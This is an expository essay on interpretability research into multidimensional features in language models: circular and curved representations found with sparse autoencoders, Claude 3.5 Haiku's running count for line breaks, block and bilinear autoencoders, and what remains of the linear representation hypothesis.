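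In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit of a year, firing once every ten years, and others represented the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat these latents as pieces of one curve, though they could also be read as a sign that a year is two features.

They also found that latents for the same curve can have dissimilar decoder directions, so grouping latents by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss some curves. Looking at which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better. This method revealed a curve that nobody had been looking for, for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

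### A running count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed account of how a model uses a curved feature concerns line breaks. Many documents have lines of limited width, and a model that continues one has to detect when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum".

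The model keeps a running count of the characters in the line. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe still predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985), which would normally suggest a single direction. Ten latents from a method related to the SAE followed the curve. Each was active over a range of counts, with wider ranges for higher counts, and usually two were active at a time.

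Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Making this swap within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the six-dimensional subspace harmed predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other tokens.

They also explain why one dimension wouldn't do. To fit 150 distinguishable counts on a single ray, the model would need either enormous differences in length or very small gaps. A curve also allows rotation, which makes comparison easy. In a simplified version with a circle, let the count i lie at the angle iα and the line width k at kα. If an attention head rotates the count forward by mα, the inner product of the two vectors is

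cos((k − i − m)α)

The inner product is largest when exactly m characters remain, and the same rotation works for every line width. If counts and widths were each represented in one dimension, the inner product would be i × k, which grows with both and has no peak near the end of the line. In the real model, several heads rotate the count curve by different amounts. The vectors for counts and widths had cosines of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but after one head's transformation the best-matching pairs had cosines close to 1.

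The smooth curve is made of averages, and the activations for single tokens can be much more scattered. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a fixed helix to a language model's layer 5 activations for individual tokens. The helix explained only 18 per cent of the variance over counts from 20 to 300. A different curve might fit better, but the claim that the model stores the count on a helix at best describes the typical case.

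### Autoencoders that look for planes and curves

If features can have several dimensions, one option is to let an autoencoder's units have several too. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) divide the code into blocks and limit the number of active blocks instead of active latents. The latents can be negative, so a block of two can add any point in a plane to the reconstruction. The length of the block's code represents how strongly a concept is present, and its direction represents which version of the concept it is.

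On artificial data made from known circles, spheres and other shapes, these blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. On the image model DINOv3, the average block used between two and four dimensions even when the researchers allowed it sixteen. An autoencoder built from planes will return planes whether or not the network has any, so a block that uses only a few of its available dimensions is better evidence that the network itself has multidimensional features. Many concepts could still be one-dimensional even though the average is higher.

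Using groups of six latents on GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether a group that detects a family of concepts, such as weekdays, also encodes which member is present. A linear classifier that read one group was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the best ordinary SAE with up to six latents. On Mistral 7B, a single group represented the whole ring of months. Removing that group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of a month name from 86 to 41 per cent in prompts that called for one.

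The groups preserved slightly less of GPT-2's ability to predict text, and automatic labels described them less accurately than they described ordinary latents. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. Few people would call that a single feature, so even if features are subspaces rather than directions, researchers still have to decide where one feature ends and the next begins.

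Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, instead give each latent a quadratic formula. For a circle it could be

z = (w₁ · h)² + (w₂ · h)²

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the circle's plane, z is the squared radius, which is constant around the circle. One latent can therefore detect the whole circle, and the two inner products give the position on it. On a small Qwen 3.5 model, latents that combined several directions gave lower reconstruction error than single-direction latents. When autoencoders differed only in their sparsity penalty, 15 to 50 per cent of their individual latents matched, but the overall subspaces their latents covered matched by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing these latents changes the model's behaviour.

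### Whether later layers read the circle or its pieces

When an SAE splits a circle into several features, those features may still be the units that later layers use. The month circle, for example, could come from twelve one-dimensional features, one for each month. If their directions lie in a plane, 30 degrees apart, and only one is active at a time, the activations are the same twelve points that a single circular feature would give.

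The test for reducibility doesn't settle whether a feature can be more than a single direction. If a network represented the twelve months along twelve perpendicular axes, the test would count them as separate parts, because they never occur together. If the network represented them in a plane instead, no rotation could separate them, and the test would count them as one feature even if every later layer used them as twelve.

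Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from one day or colour to the next and found that the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. Overlapping pieces would also produce this, so smooth steering doesn't settle the question either. In the experiment by Engels and colleagues, the answer had to be one of seven days, so the plane would divide into sectors on either view.

A better experiment would look at where later neurons switch on and off. A neuron that reads a plane takes an inner product, so its input varies as a cosine of the angle on either view, but its threshold can differ. For example,

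ReLU(cos(θ − φ) − cos(π/n))

is positive only when θ is within π/n of φ. A layer with n of these neurons, one for each latent's direction, really would read the SAE's pieces. A researcher could move the activation around the circle in steps much smaller than a piece, keep everything else fixed, and record the angle at which each later neuron switches. The next step would be to compare these angles with the borders between latents in SAEs of several widths. The borders move when the SAE gets wider, but the network's own switching points can't. If they match the borders in one SAE, its latents are good candidates for the network's units. If they match none, the network may use pieces of its own, as in the Apollo group's example of a curve in 100 pieces. If later layers only rotate or project the whole circle, the circle is the better unit.

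The evidence is mixed on whether a feature can be more than a single direction. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one rotation works for every line width, which favours treating the curve as the unit for that step. The image model InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curved lines, each for a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues recovered all the orientations in a single block and called the many SAE latents for them an artifact of the method. But the network's own neurons also divide the orientations. The answer could therefore differ between layers of the same model.

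Gurnee and colleagues regard latents and curves as two descriptions of the same thing. They needed the latents to discover the curve, which then gave a simpler account of the computation. This seems to me a sound way to work, although it gives up on the idea that either description is the one the network actually uses.

### What the linear representation hypothesis still claims

Engels and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. One is that every feature lies along a line. The other is that an activation is a sum of a few features out of many. A circle contradicts only the claim about lines. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* writes the multidimensional version as

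h = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + … + S_m f_m

where fᵢ is now a short list of numbers instead of one number, and the columns of the matrix Sᵢ are the directions that feature i may use. On any input most of the fᵢ are zero. If every list has length 1, this is the old formula again.

Even a circle fits the old formula if we count its coordinates as features, since

(cos θ, sin θ) = cos θ × (1, 0) + sin θ × (0, 1)

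The two "properties" would be the cosine and the sine of the day of the week. Nobody would list these as concepts, and any other pair of perpendicular axes would work as well. So the disagreement is less about whether activations are sums than about what the terms should be. Without restrictions, the multidimensional version would be trivial, because a single feature with as many dimensions as the layer would fit every possible activation. Engels and colleagues therefore require features to be low-dimensional and irreducible.

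If some features are multidimensional, a feature space can't have just one axis per feature. Suppose a layer represents 100 one-dimensional features and 10 circles. Listing the values of these 110 features takes 120 numbers, because each circle needs two. An SAE that gives each circle 16 latents would have 260 latents. The choice of axes for each circle is arbitrary, so a given axis of feature space may not stand for anything.

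The distances between days also depend on the circle. If each day had its own axis, any two days would be equally far apart. On a circle of radius 1, Monday is 0.87 from Sunday and Tuesday but 1.95 from Thursday and Friday. A model needs the order of the week to work out what day comes two days after Monday, and a list with one value per day leaves that order out.
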